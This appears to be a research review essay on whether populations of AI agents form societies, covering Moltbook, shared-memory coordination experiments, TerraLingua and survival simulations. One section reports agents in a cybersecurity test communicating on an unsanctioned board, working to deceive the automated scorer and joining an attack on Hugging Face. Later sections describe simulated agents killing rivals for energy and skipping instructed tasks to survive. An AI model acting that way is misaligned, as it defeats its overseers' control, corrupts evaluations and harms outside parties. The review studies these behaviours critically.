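Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Only 3.3% of links from one agent to another were reciprocated, compared with 22% for followers on Twitter and 30–60% for interactions in other human communities. Agents did not join 91.4% of the discussions under their own posts. An argument classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they replied to. It labelled 34.2% as support and only 0.01% as conflict, but it was trained on human debates and may misjudge text by agents. Votes did little to sort good contributions from bad, since 97.3% of comments received no upvotes and a post's length had almost no correlation with its score.

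Some of these figures understate how much the agents interact. The crawler recorded no replies to comments in 85.6% of discussions, but it missed some nested comments. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments, though few had long reply chains. Low reciprocity is also more a sign of little conversation than of little influence, since an agent can pick up an idea from a post without replying. Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, argue that comparisons with human networks are not very useful because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether Moltbook is a thin imitation of a human forum or has another kind of social behaviour.

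The most original part of *Form Without Function* traces this behaviour to Moltbook's instructions. Using archived copies, the researchers identified six changes and compared activity before and after each, usually over seven days on either side. A limit on comments in January had no visible effect. The other five were followed by large shifts:

| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
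| 5 February | Checklist runs every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | 90% of posts receive a comment | 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents' first 24 hours | 32.9 first-day actions per new agent | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the largest submolt | 24,055 such posts a day there | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | 12,176 posts a day | 31,629 |
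| About 1 March | New checklist | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents changed their behaviour almost at once when given strict limits, but ignored general advice until it became a step in the checklist. Upvoting, for instance, was recommended but not a checklist step before March.

The individual effects are less certain than they look in the table, because every agent received the new instructions and there was no comparison group. The February limits allowed new agents 20 comments on their first day, but their average fell from 29 to about 0.4 after the change, which the limit alone can't explain. Another study of the site found that on 9 February, the day after the change, 96% of posts were automated messages for creating a crypto token. Many of the new agents had probably come only to post these. The drop after the ban on promotion is also smaller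 as a share of activity, since cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% of posts in that submolt.

The March checklist fits the researchers' conclusion poorly. They attribute the halving of posts to its advice not to post merely because some time had passed, but this advice set no limit on posting. The same checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority, yet agents did not reply more under their own posts in the four days for which there are data. It also made upvoting an explicit step, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that much of what agents did on a visit depended on the checklist. For example, the only submolt named in the instructions' code examples was also the site's largest, with 63% of all posts, though most of those posts were token messages.

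### Did agents adapt to their communities?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding that agents ignore feedback. They followed 148,000 agents until the end of February and identified each one's most upvoted post. An agent that posted steadily and succeeded at a random moment would make, on average, 50% of its posts after that success. Agents with the highest karma, a running total of approval, made about 60% of their posts afterward, but agents with less karma made only about 35%.

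They also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their profile descriptions after their greatest success in votes. However, agents' posts and comments were already becoming less similar to their descriptions during their first week, and more than half of all posts in the dataset were token messages. Showing that the votes caused the change would require comparing these agents with similar ones that received no such votes.

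The study's evidence on objections is better. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, it found 886 posts discussing the flood of token messages, 305 of them complaints. These agents were clearly responding to what was on the site. However, the study does not show that the complaints changed anyone's behaviour, and 305 is a small number on a site with a million posts.

Li, Li and Zhou's comparison with the site-wide average could have missed adaptation within individual communities, called submolts. A later study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), looked for it in 42 submolts over 100 days. Vocabularies grew further apart in 816 of the 861 pairs of submolts. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 submolts and significantly less alike within 8. This convergence within submolts was strongest in small, specialized communities.

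Agents that stayed for at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not grow more alike in any of the submolts (Moltbook's communities) that were converging overall. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined. Their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to its typical content, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen community. Agents that wrote more like their community also stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks compared with 3.4). Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities became distinct mainly because suitable agents arrived and stayed, not because agents changed.

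If so, a community can acquire a recognizable character without socializing anyone, and the difference in length of stay would be a weak form of selection. But newcomers' first posts could also fit because the agents adapted immediately, not because they had always written that way. An agent about to post in a submolt on cybersecurity can read the submolt's name and recent posts and write something suitable. The researchers checked that profile descriptions could not explain the match, but descriptions predict little of what agents write on Moltbook anyway. Comparing the same agent's posts in several communities would be a better test.

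This distinction between immediate and lasting adaptation explains much of the disagreement about Moltbook. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes simulations in which an agent that disclosed private information led others to disclose more, and concludes that agents can be influenced by what they read without internalizing any norm. Li, Li and Zhou looked for changes that lasted across many posts, so they could easily have missed an influence that affected only the next reply.

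### What follows for other populations?

Moltbook is a good counterexample to the idea that enough agents exchanging enough messages will become a society. It does not show whether a larger population makes this more or less likely, because nobody has run a smaller Moltbook with the same agents and instructions. Moltbook's large population also turned over quickly. Of the agents with at least five recorded actions, 92.7% had stopped at least two days before the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, so few stayed long enough to be socialized. Li, Han and colleagues found that submolts (communities on Moltbook) with more newcomers converged less.

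Weak memory is a plausible cause, but the studies disagree about what the agents remembered. Li, Li and Zhou list them as having individual memory, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues write that they had no memory that lasted between sessions. Memory probably varied with the owner's set-up. Many agents have a file called SOUL.md, in which the owner describes their personality. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that this file affects behaviour more than social feedback does. Some agents can edit the file themselves, and in documented cases their personalities have drifted as a result. Lasting change was therefore possible for some agents. A fair test of the memory explanation would compare agents that keep notes about their interactions with otherwise identical agents that do not.

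The absence of a common goal may matter more. Agents in the naming game reached agreement with a record of only five past games, but they gained points by matching, whereas Moltbook offered no reward for agreement. The token messages are an exception, because creating tokens gave accounts a reason to use exactly the same format, and 57% of the posts in Feng and colleagues' dataset used it. Li, Li and Zhou take a similar episode as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when there is an incentive. But owners may have told their agents to create tokens, in which case humans did most of the coordinating.

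Scheduled posting also limits what can be inferred from Moltbook. If an agent follows a checklist each time it runs, and the checklist doesn't mention its earlier conversations, its failure to return to them is weak evidence of what it would do with more freedom. Agents that decide for themselves when to act, or that need one another's help to finish a job, might behave quite differently.

The agents on the wiki did become a society. Each ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, yet they used the wiki's pages to help one another pass their test without being asked to cooperate. Moltbook also keeps its posts where later agents can find them, so a shared record alone cannot explain the difference between the two groups. The wiki's agents all faced the same test, and a note left by one could immediately help the next.

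## Does a shared, lasting record lead agents to coordinate?

Moltbook kept its agents' posts for months, but few agents built on them. A shared record helps only if agents add something useful to it and others find it in time. Several experiments from 2026 examine these two steps separately.

### How agents without memory can use a record

An agent that keeps nothing between calls can still coordinate with others by stigmergy, through the traces it leaves:

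1. **Write.** The agent saves a text under a name, or key, in a store that outlasts the call.
2. **Find.** A later agent lists the keys, searches, or guesses a likely key.
3. **Read.** The saved text enters that agent's prompt and can affect what it does next.
4. **Revise.** The agent saves a changed version, which becomes the starting point for the next reader.

The loop can break at any of these steps. In *TerraLingua* (2026), for example, groups were fragmented and loosely structured when agents could not read the artifacts others had left. Traces may also need to be plentiful. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) cites work by Khushiyant in which traces outperformed private memory only above a certain density.

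An idea can last longer than any single copy of it if agents keep rewriting it. Suppose that software deletes each entry after 16 cycles, and that in each cycle while a copy exists, agents write the idea down again with probability q. The idea disappears only after 16 cycles in a row without a new copy, which takes on average ((1 − q)⁻¹⁶ − 1)/q cycles. That average is about 44 cycles when q is 0.1 and about 1,000 when q is 0.3.

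### Three agents and a store that decays

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, set up almost exactly this situation. Three agents started each cycle with no memory of earlier ones. Their system prompt was "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" and their only other instruction was "Cycle [n]. Continue your work." They had tools for sending messages and for listing, reading, writing and extending entries in a shared store. Each agent could write up to 5,000 characters per cycle.

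After each cycle, software damaged the stored entries and messages by corrupting letters and digits at random. The probability depended on an entry's age a, in cycles:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(a − 10)))

This is about 3% at three cycles, 50% at ten and 95% at sixteen, when the software deleted the entry. Keys stayed readable until then. Text added to an existing entry had its own age, so an agent had to write an old paragraph out again to preserve it; adding a new one below it did not help.

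Jones and Hauert ran ten populations for 100 cycles each. Five combined Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the other five had two Kimi agents and one Gemini. Each population wrote between 75,000 and 149,000 words, about as much as a novel, mostly stories and descriptions of invented worlds. By the end the store typically held 100 to 150 keys, of which the agents read only about eight per cycle. The populations managed this in three ways:

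| Strategy | Runs | How agents stored text | Stored text already corrupted when read | Written text never read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 4 | Kept adding to a few large entries | 38–52% | 2–9% |
| Writers | 4 | Wrote fresh entries each cycle, with the cycle number in the key | 5–18% | 5–31% |
| Explorers | 2 | Created hundreds of descriptive keys and used the list of keys as a memory | 20–41% | 36–43% |

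The Explorers had found a gap in the decay rule, which did not cover keys. A key such as "garden_fragment_6_the_breathing_body" therefore preserved its idea in full, even if no agent ever opened the entry.

Both combinations of models produced all three strategies, so the models and prompts did not determine the strategy. Early chance events probably determined it, as in the naming game. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often each strategy would appear.

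The researchers searched the stored text for names, invented words and capitalised phrases to test whether anything outlasted deletion. A term counted as persistent if it occurred in only one of the ten runs and agents used it at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. Many terms met these criteria, including "Aetheria", "Ghost-Orchard" and "Pattern Symphony". Names lasted longest, some for almost the entire run, while invented words rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles.

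Another test compared the text with shuffled copies of itself. In all ten runs, passages with similar meanings more than 15 cycles apart formed more structured patterns in the original than in the shuffled copies.

### Could training produce the same persistence?

The agents share much of their training, so a term might recur because the models tend to produce it, even if no agent has read it in the store. A name that they produced this way in two cycles out of five would usually meet the limits on span, frequency and gaps.

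Requiring a term to occur in only one run is a good defence against this. Agents in different runs saw the same prompts apart from the store and the messages, so a habit of the model should show up in most runs with that model. If agents use a name in nearly every cycle of one run and never in the other nine, something in that run must have carried it from cycle to cycle.

But the requirement applies only to exact terms, and similar themes recur across runs. Three of the ten runs had some kind of garden among their most common unique terms, and two had an archive. The choice of "Void Garden" over "Ghost-Garden" probably depended on the store, but the recurring theme of eerie gardens seems to come from the models. The cycle number in the prompt was another influence from outside the store. In one run the persistent terms included "semiprime" and "Harshad", both types of whole number, so the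 agents were probably commenting on the number they had just received.

Shuffling the text shows only that the order of the passages is not random. Exchanging the stores of two runs halfway through would be a better control. If the names moved with the stores, the record was carrying them, but if each population soon went back to its old names, the models were supplying them. Emptying the store after every cycle in another run would show what the agents write from the cycle number alone.

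Neither control would show that agents need to *share* a store. Three agents that each had a private decaying store might keep their terms just as long. Jones and Hauert also did not vary the rate of decay, so it is unknown whether decay encouraged the agents to summarise and rewrite or merely hindered them.

The prompt also had a large effect. Without a directive such as "Explore and play!", agents tended to check their messages, find an empty store and conclude that they had nothing to do. The tool for listing other agents described them as "agents you can collaborate with", so collaboration was partly suggested, although nobody suggested how to organise the store.

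### Two halves of one calculation

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose prompts did not mention other agents. In each trial, four copies of one model received short arithmetic tasks. Two of the tasks were halves of a single calculation, and neither agent had the number it needed for the other half. The researchers told each agent only that its workspace had a store where it could keep intermediate work on long tasks to avoid repeating it. At each step, an agent could list the store's keys, read an entry, write an entry or submit an answer.

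In one trial with GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to find C_B, the digit sum of 861298, and agent 2 had to find C_A, the digit sum of 659838. Both had to report C_A times C_B. Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a different sequence, which they could do without help.

| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 | Agents 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists keys: none | Lists keys: none | List keys: none |
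| 1 | Saves C_B = 34 | Saves C_A = 39 | Save 52 and 77 under the same key, so 77 replaces 52 |
| 2 | Lists keys and sees C_A | Lists keys and sees C_B | Read the shared key and get 77 |
| 3 | Reads C_A: 39 | Reads C_B: 34 | Submit 52 and 77, both correct |
| 4 | Lists keys again | Lists keys again | |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 | |

The whole exchange took under three minutes. Agent 1 read agent 3's result by accident, because both had chosen the key "eighth_term". Agent 1 noted that the stored 77 was wrong for its own task and submitted 52 instead. This counts as reading another agent's entry, but it was a key collision and not useful coordination.

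Abrahamsson and colleagues then gave each agent a private store and kept the prompts and tools the same. With the shared store, both agents in a pair had answered correctly in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher repeated the experiment with separately written software. With private stores, both agents answered correctly in 0 of 50 trials in each version.

This result was almost guaranteed, since neither agent could work out its partner's half from its own task, but it does rule out lucky guesses and hidden leaks between agents. When the partner's value never arrived, agents saved their own results just as often as before and then checked the store more often.

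### Writing something down, then looking again

The prompt included one sentence of general advice, telling agents to persist through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions of the experiment, removing the instruction to check again reduced the number of trials in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50.

The step-by-step records show why. All the paired agents looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and their partners typically saved a result one step later. With the advice, 99 of 100 paired agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the repeat looked again, and all of those read their partner's value. Without the advice, none looked again, and at least one paired agent saved a result in only 28 and 23 of the 50 trials, compared with all 50 when they had the advice.

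So the coordination depended on an instruction that did not mention coordination. Most designers would consider it ordinary good practice, so this kind of influence is easy to miss when reading a prompt.

Models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. The table covers the main study, in which every prompt included the advice to check again:

| Model | Trials where a paired agent saved something | Trials with any read of another agent's entry | Trials where both paired agents were correct | Both correct in the repeat |
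|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | too few valid trials |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
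| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |

More capable models did not always coordinate better. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually succeeded, while the larger Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. The weaker coordinators could read the store without trouble. When the researchers put the partner's value there before the trial began, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 trials and Gemini 3.7 Flash in all 50. Across all models, when a list of keys showed another agent's entry, an agent went on to read such an entry in 98% of trials.

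The repeat strongly supports the overall pattern because the second researcher worked from a written protocol without access to the original system, and both researchers fixed their main design decisions before exchanging results. The repeat also showed that the measurements can be fragile. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of its 50 trials because it put several operations in one reply, which the software rejected. The same model had never done this in the original version, where requests reached it by a different route.

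Coordination was much rarer in an earlier version by the second researcher, which used newly written prompts. GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in 41 of 50 trials, but both answered correctly in only 13. These prompts told each agent that the other value was not given and let it choose its own keys. The model also ran with less reasoning effort, so we can't attribute the drop to the wording alone.

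### Using a trace without intending to communicate

An agent that reads a partner's result and uses it has been influenced by the partner, but the partner may not have written the result for anyone else. Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish these two claims. They have good evidence that agents influence each other, but only weak evidence that agents intend to.

With the usual advice, GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results in every trial, whether the store was shared or private. They could not tell which kind of store they had, so note-taking is enough to explain why they saved their results. The equal rates do not show what they would do if they knew other agents would read their entries. The recorded reasoning also supports the note-taking explanation, since only 21 of the 381 paired agents that read another agent's entry had referred to another worker or process, and none of the 21 was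 a GPT-6 Astra agent. However, such records can be incomplete, and the search for these references was not planned in advance.

The task also helped by supplying the keys. An agent that needs C_A would naturally look for an entry called C_A, and its partner would store the value under that key. About two-thirds of the reads in the original version used keys from the task text. When agents had to choose keys themselves, GPT-5 nano often picked generic ones such as "calc" and "temp". Its agents read one another's entries in 17 of 50 trials, mostly because one agent had overwritten another's note. No pair solved its task.

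This clearly demonstrates stigmergy, but only a small part of self-organization. Each trial ended after at most 20 steps per agent, so no habit had time to outlast the agents that started it, and the researchers had designed the two halves to fit together.

### Devices as blueprints

A record becomes more powerful if later agents can improve what they find in it. Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) placed hundreds of initially identical agents in SwarmWorld, a simulated environment where the agents could build devices and write programs to control them. According to Envisioning's summary of the study, *SwarmWorld* (2026), a simulator checked whether the devices worked and tested them against unfamiliar disturbances after the agents had gone. An agent therefore couldn't succeed just by describing a device well.

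Abrahamsson and colleagues report that the agents divided into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators, although nobody had assigned these roles, and that later agents copied and refined devices left by earlier ones. Most reuse began when an agent came across a device rather than when another agent told it about one.

Pal, Wang and Buehler compared these societies with the best results from many agents searching alone. The societies built a wider range of devices that coped better with disturbances, but agents searching alone remained competitive at finding the single best device. They called this a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026).

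A simple calculation suggests why it is hard for a society of agents to beat independent agents when only the single best device counts. Suppose 100 agents each produce a design, and the quality of the designs follows a bell curve. If the designs are independent, the best one is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the agents copy from one another so that any two designs have a correlation of 0.5, the best is expected to be only about 1.8 above average. Sharing must therefore raise the average by roughly 0.7 standard deviations to make up the difference. Sharing is less of a disadvantage when the goal is a whole set of working devices that somebody has to maintain.

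### When sharing beats working alone

Sharing can also improve a group's single best result if agents build on each other's discoveries without all doing the same thing. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave teams of identical agents a shared directory with a message log and a record of scores. The agents had no roles or leader, but their prompt told them to coordinate. Each was supposed to choose an approach that no other agent had claimed, publish its findings, and adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better. Even then, it was supposed to keep one variation of its own.

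One test used 25 puzzle games whose rules the agents had to discover by playing. Teams of three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed 4.6% of games, as many as the best of 13 agents working independently. Teams of five completed 8.0%, as many as the best of 33. The gains came from only four games. In one of them, single agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. The 64 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time.

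A packing problem shows how one idea passed through a team. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible:

1. The first agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and the score hardly moved.
2. The second rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made the search fast enough to compare every orientation of a piece.
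3. The third counted contact with the walls of the rectangle as well.

The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone and a previous record of 0.894. This is one successful run out of 20, so it is stronger evidence of what sharing can achieve than of its typical effect.

Coordination did not always help. When five agents had to split the moves normally given to one, they did worse on two games than a single agent with the same total. On a set of programming tasks where agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better, teams of two did no better than two independent agents. Park and colleagues conclude that sharing helps when agents have enough resources to explore and a clear measure of progress.

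*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its agents could study one another's skills, but reading drew on the same budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) as acting. The agents did build on their peers' skills, but when they decided for themselves when and from whom to learn, populations did no better than independent learners that spent the same number of tokens. Park and colleagues wrote rules that protected variety and limited copying, and their agents shared a goal. These conditions may explain much of the difference in results.

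### A message board that nobody planned

In July 2026, AI agents coordinated during a difficult cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 of the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed METR's count, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

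The board supported an organization with some continuity. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created it handed its accumulated work to a successor when its own computing budget ran low. The successor then assigned jobs to others, and the group developed its own management rules. Much of the work went into finding a way to deceive the test's automated scorer. According to the account published by Redwood Research, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments.

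This is strong evidence that agents can build an organization that no person designed, but weaker evidence about how often they will. Axios reports that tens of thousands of agents were on the test, so at most about 6% used the board. The agents also had unusually good reasons to cooperate, since they faced the same hard test and could all benefit from the same trick. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype not intended for release, so other models might have behaved differently.

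The incident also fits the distinction between using a trace and intending to communicate. Lütje cites OpenAI's finding that unauthorised communication usually began with agents saving notes for themselves as external memory. Once other agents found the notes, they could use the same place as a message board. By then the agents plainly meant to communicate, unlike most of those in the arithmetic experiment.

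Lütje's own study covers 14,591 revisions, made between 24 May and 2 July, to the public wiki that OpenAI's agents had used a few weeks earlier. The agents settled on common formats for their notes within a day, but it is less clear that they learned these formats from one another. Among newcomers whose first page did not yet use a particular marker, 40% of those who later adopted it had requested other pages containing it, compared with 32% of those who did not adopt it. Lütje first took this as a sign that agents learned markers from one another, but withdrew that reading because agents that behave alike may visit the same pages and choose the same markers anyway.

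The notes may also have helped less than they seem to have. Lütje grouped the agents into cohorts and could follow the progress of 510 of them. Those that coordinated more did not reliably get further, even when they had clearly received an answer in advance. Lütje could see progress only through what agents wrote, and few cohorts had clearly received such answers, so he could have missed a real benefit. But the agents never reported learning whether an answer was correct, and Park and colleagues found no advantage from sharing when agents lacked reliable feedback.

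## What changes when agents can run out of resources and die?

The agents in the shared-store experiments lost nothing if their notes were useless. In other simulations, agents use energy to stay active and die when they run out. This is a crude form of selection, because agents that fail to get enough energy disappear. It also lets researchers see whether anything a population builds can outlast its builders, though the whole population may die before building anything.

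### How agents live and die in TerraLingua

The most detailed experiments took place in TerraLingua, a simulated world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. It is a grid of 50 × 50 cells whose opposite edges connect. Each run in *TerraLingua* started with 20 agents, all using the same DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. At every step, an agent sees its surroundings and a short note it wrote to itself on the previous step, and then chooses one action. The main rules are:

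- An agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses one at each step. Entering a cell with food adds the food's value, often 10 units. At zero, the agent dies.
- No agent lives longer than 100 steps, however well it eats.
- An agent can pay 50 units to produce an offspring, which inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's personality scores. These scores, for traits such as honesty and dominance, appear in the prompt.
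- Agents can send messages to others nearby, give them energy or steal it.
- An agent can leave an artifact, a text of up to 500 tokens, in its cell. Agents that enter the cell later can read it, edit it, carry it away or destroy it.

An agent that lives for all 100 steps and has one offspring uses 150 units of energy, so it has to find ten food items worth 10 units each. If no agent reproduces, the whole population is dead by step 100.

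The standard prompt tells agents that they have no set goal and may explore, survive, cooperate, compete or fight. Food is scarce and concentrated in certain areas. The researchers consider the design consistent with Soros and Stanley's four conditions for open-ended evolution.

### Eight versions of the same world

The researchers compared this standard world with seven variations. Each version had five runs of up to 3,000 steps. They give exact averages for six of the eight:

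| Version | What changed | Average survival (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Unreadable artifacts | Agents can write artifacts but cannot see existing ones | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Rules only | The prompt has no text about goals | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Longer context | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundant food | Food is plentiful and evenly spread, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
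| Creative prompt | The prompt encourages creativity and innovation | 108 | 9.62 |

In one of the other two versions, agents had no personality scores. In the other, they spent 10 units of energy on each artifact, and their populations died out quickly.

The creative prompt had the largest effect. Agents wrote almost twice as many artifacts each, but they seldom looked for food and almost never reproduced, so a typical population barely outlasted its first generation, even though the prompt had asked agents to balance creativity and survival. Removing the text about goals cut artifacts per agent by more than half but hardly changed survival.

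The agents with abundant food also had a longer context than agents in the standard world, so a fairer comparison is with the longer-context version, which differs only in the amount and distribution of food. Populations survived for 419 steps on average when food was plentiful and 755 when it was scarce. Groups with plentiful food also showed more aggression and more territorial conflict than groups in any other version. The researchers conclude that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but survival varied widely between runs, and each version was run only five times.

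Showing agents their last 20 steps more than halved survival compared with the standard world. The researchers suggest that the extra text overloaded the agents, which is plausible for a model of this size but may not hold for stronger ones. An agent's context also disappears when it dies, and no other agent can read it, whereas an artifact can stay in the grid indefinitely.

Populations that could not read artifacts survived longest, even though their agents stole energy much more often and showed less altruism. When agents could read artifacts, their groups had more division of labour and shared memory, so artifacts probably helped agents coordinate. But reading may also have distracted them from finding food.

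### Did agents build on one another's artifacts?

To trace how ideas developed, the researchers gave a Claude model each new artifact along with what its author had seen, remembered and thought. The model listed the earlier artifacts that had influenced the new one and rated its confidence in each link. The researchers defined a lineage as a chain of links rated at least 0.7. One lineage began with notes about first meetings and offers to collaborate. These led to shared project ideas, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a master plan that also drew on maps of food.

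Another series of artifacts records a political dispute. Around step 2,600, some artifacts contained orders for all agents to report to a command hub and threats against those that refused. Over the next hundred steps, others contained calls for independence and free collaboration. At step 2,790, a new order included a threat to destroy any unauthorized collaboration. Since no agent lives longer than 100 steps, the dispute outlasted every agent that was alive when it began.

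These texts do not show that any agent obeyed. Agents give coordinates relative to their own position, so an order to report to (0,6) points to the intended cell only if agents read it where the writer wrote it. Agents can carry artifacts elsewhere, and they also use relative coordinates in messages to others. Some instructions that look like coordination could therefore have sent agents to different places.

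The next table gives the average length of the longest lineage in each version. Dividing average survival by this length gives a rough idea of how quickly lineages grew:

| Version | Longest lineage | Steps of survival per link |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 175 | 10 |
| Rules only | 152 | 10 |
| Longer context | 200 | 4 |
| Abundant food | 102 | 4 |
| Unreadable artifacts | 51 | 44 |

In the control version with unreadable artifacts, agents could not see any existing artifact, yet the Claude model still found lineages with about 51 links. Some of these links may reflect ideas that agents remembered or mentioned in messages, and others may be the model's mistakes. Lineages in the standard world were more than three times as long and grew more than four times as fast, so reading artifacts probably helped agents build on earlier work.

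The researchers also conclude that a longer context did not improve cultural development, although the table suggests a different reading. Populations with a longer context extended their lineages more than twice as fast as the standard ones, but they died sooner and so had less time to do it.

A long lineage could still consist of trivial rewordings, so a Claude model scored the novelty of each artifact from 0 to 5 relative to everything written earlier in the run. Most artifacts scored 0. In the standard world, 0.21% of artifacts scored above 4.2, compared with 1.06% when food was abundant. These scores depend heavily on when an artifact was written. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at step 0, when there was nothing to compare it with.

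The researchers measured complexity by combining four properties of the text: the rarity of its words, its size after compression, how poorly the older language model GPT-2 predicted it, and how deeply its grammar was nested. Over time, complexity was higher in the standard world (0.68 on average) than in the one with unreadable artifacts (0.60), where it depended mainly on isolated messages. However, the highest average, 0.73, came from the creative prompt, whose populations lasted for about one lifetime, so agents can write complex texts without many generations of accumulation. Size after compression also tends to rise with length, so part of any increase may mean only that agents wrote more.

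Some evidence also suggests that groups had their own shared texts. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read an artifact from that community, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Part of this difference follows from the method, because the researchers identified communities by which agents met, talked and exchanged artifacts.

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers say they compared its analyses with human assessments but do not report how closely the two agreed.

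Cognizant opened TerraLingua to the public in July 2026 and invited anyone to add an agent (*TerraLingua Is Now Open*, 2026). The lab then planted a satirical scripture whose six commandments explained how to rank well with language models. Cognizant (2026) reports that agents turned it into an ethical framework. This suggests that agents will elaborate on a text they find, but it doesn't show that they develop beliefs without outside help, since the lab supplied the text.

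### Would a starving agent attack or share?

All the agents in the TerraLingua experiments used the same model, so the results cannot show how much depended on the choice of model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) compared eight models in a simpler world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents competing for food. The prompt did not tell agents to survive, though it said they could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs.

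One test placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still cost one unit per step, so each agent had about 20 steps to live. Killing the other could roughly double that time. In a second version, the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" version | Shared, "game" version |
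|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scarcity creates a dilemma for agents, and how they respond depends largely on the model. Under the same shortage, GPT-4o killed other agents, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them resources, and GPT-4.1 did neither.

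The individual percentages are less reliable. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six per case. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one when the prompt mentioned a game. Even if that mention had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

In another test, the researchers told single agents to fetch treasure. The path was safe in some trials and crossed poison that would soon kill the agent in others. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction in every safe trial but in only a third of the dangerous ones. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed it.

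Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as a survival instinct that models acquire from human writing. That may be part of the explanation, but an agent with no wish to live could also turn back because it reasonably expected to die before collecting the treasure, which would make the task pointless.

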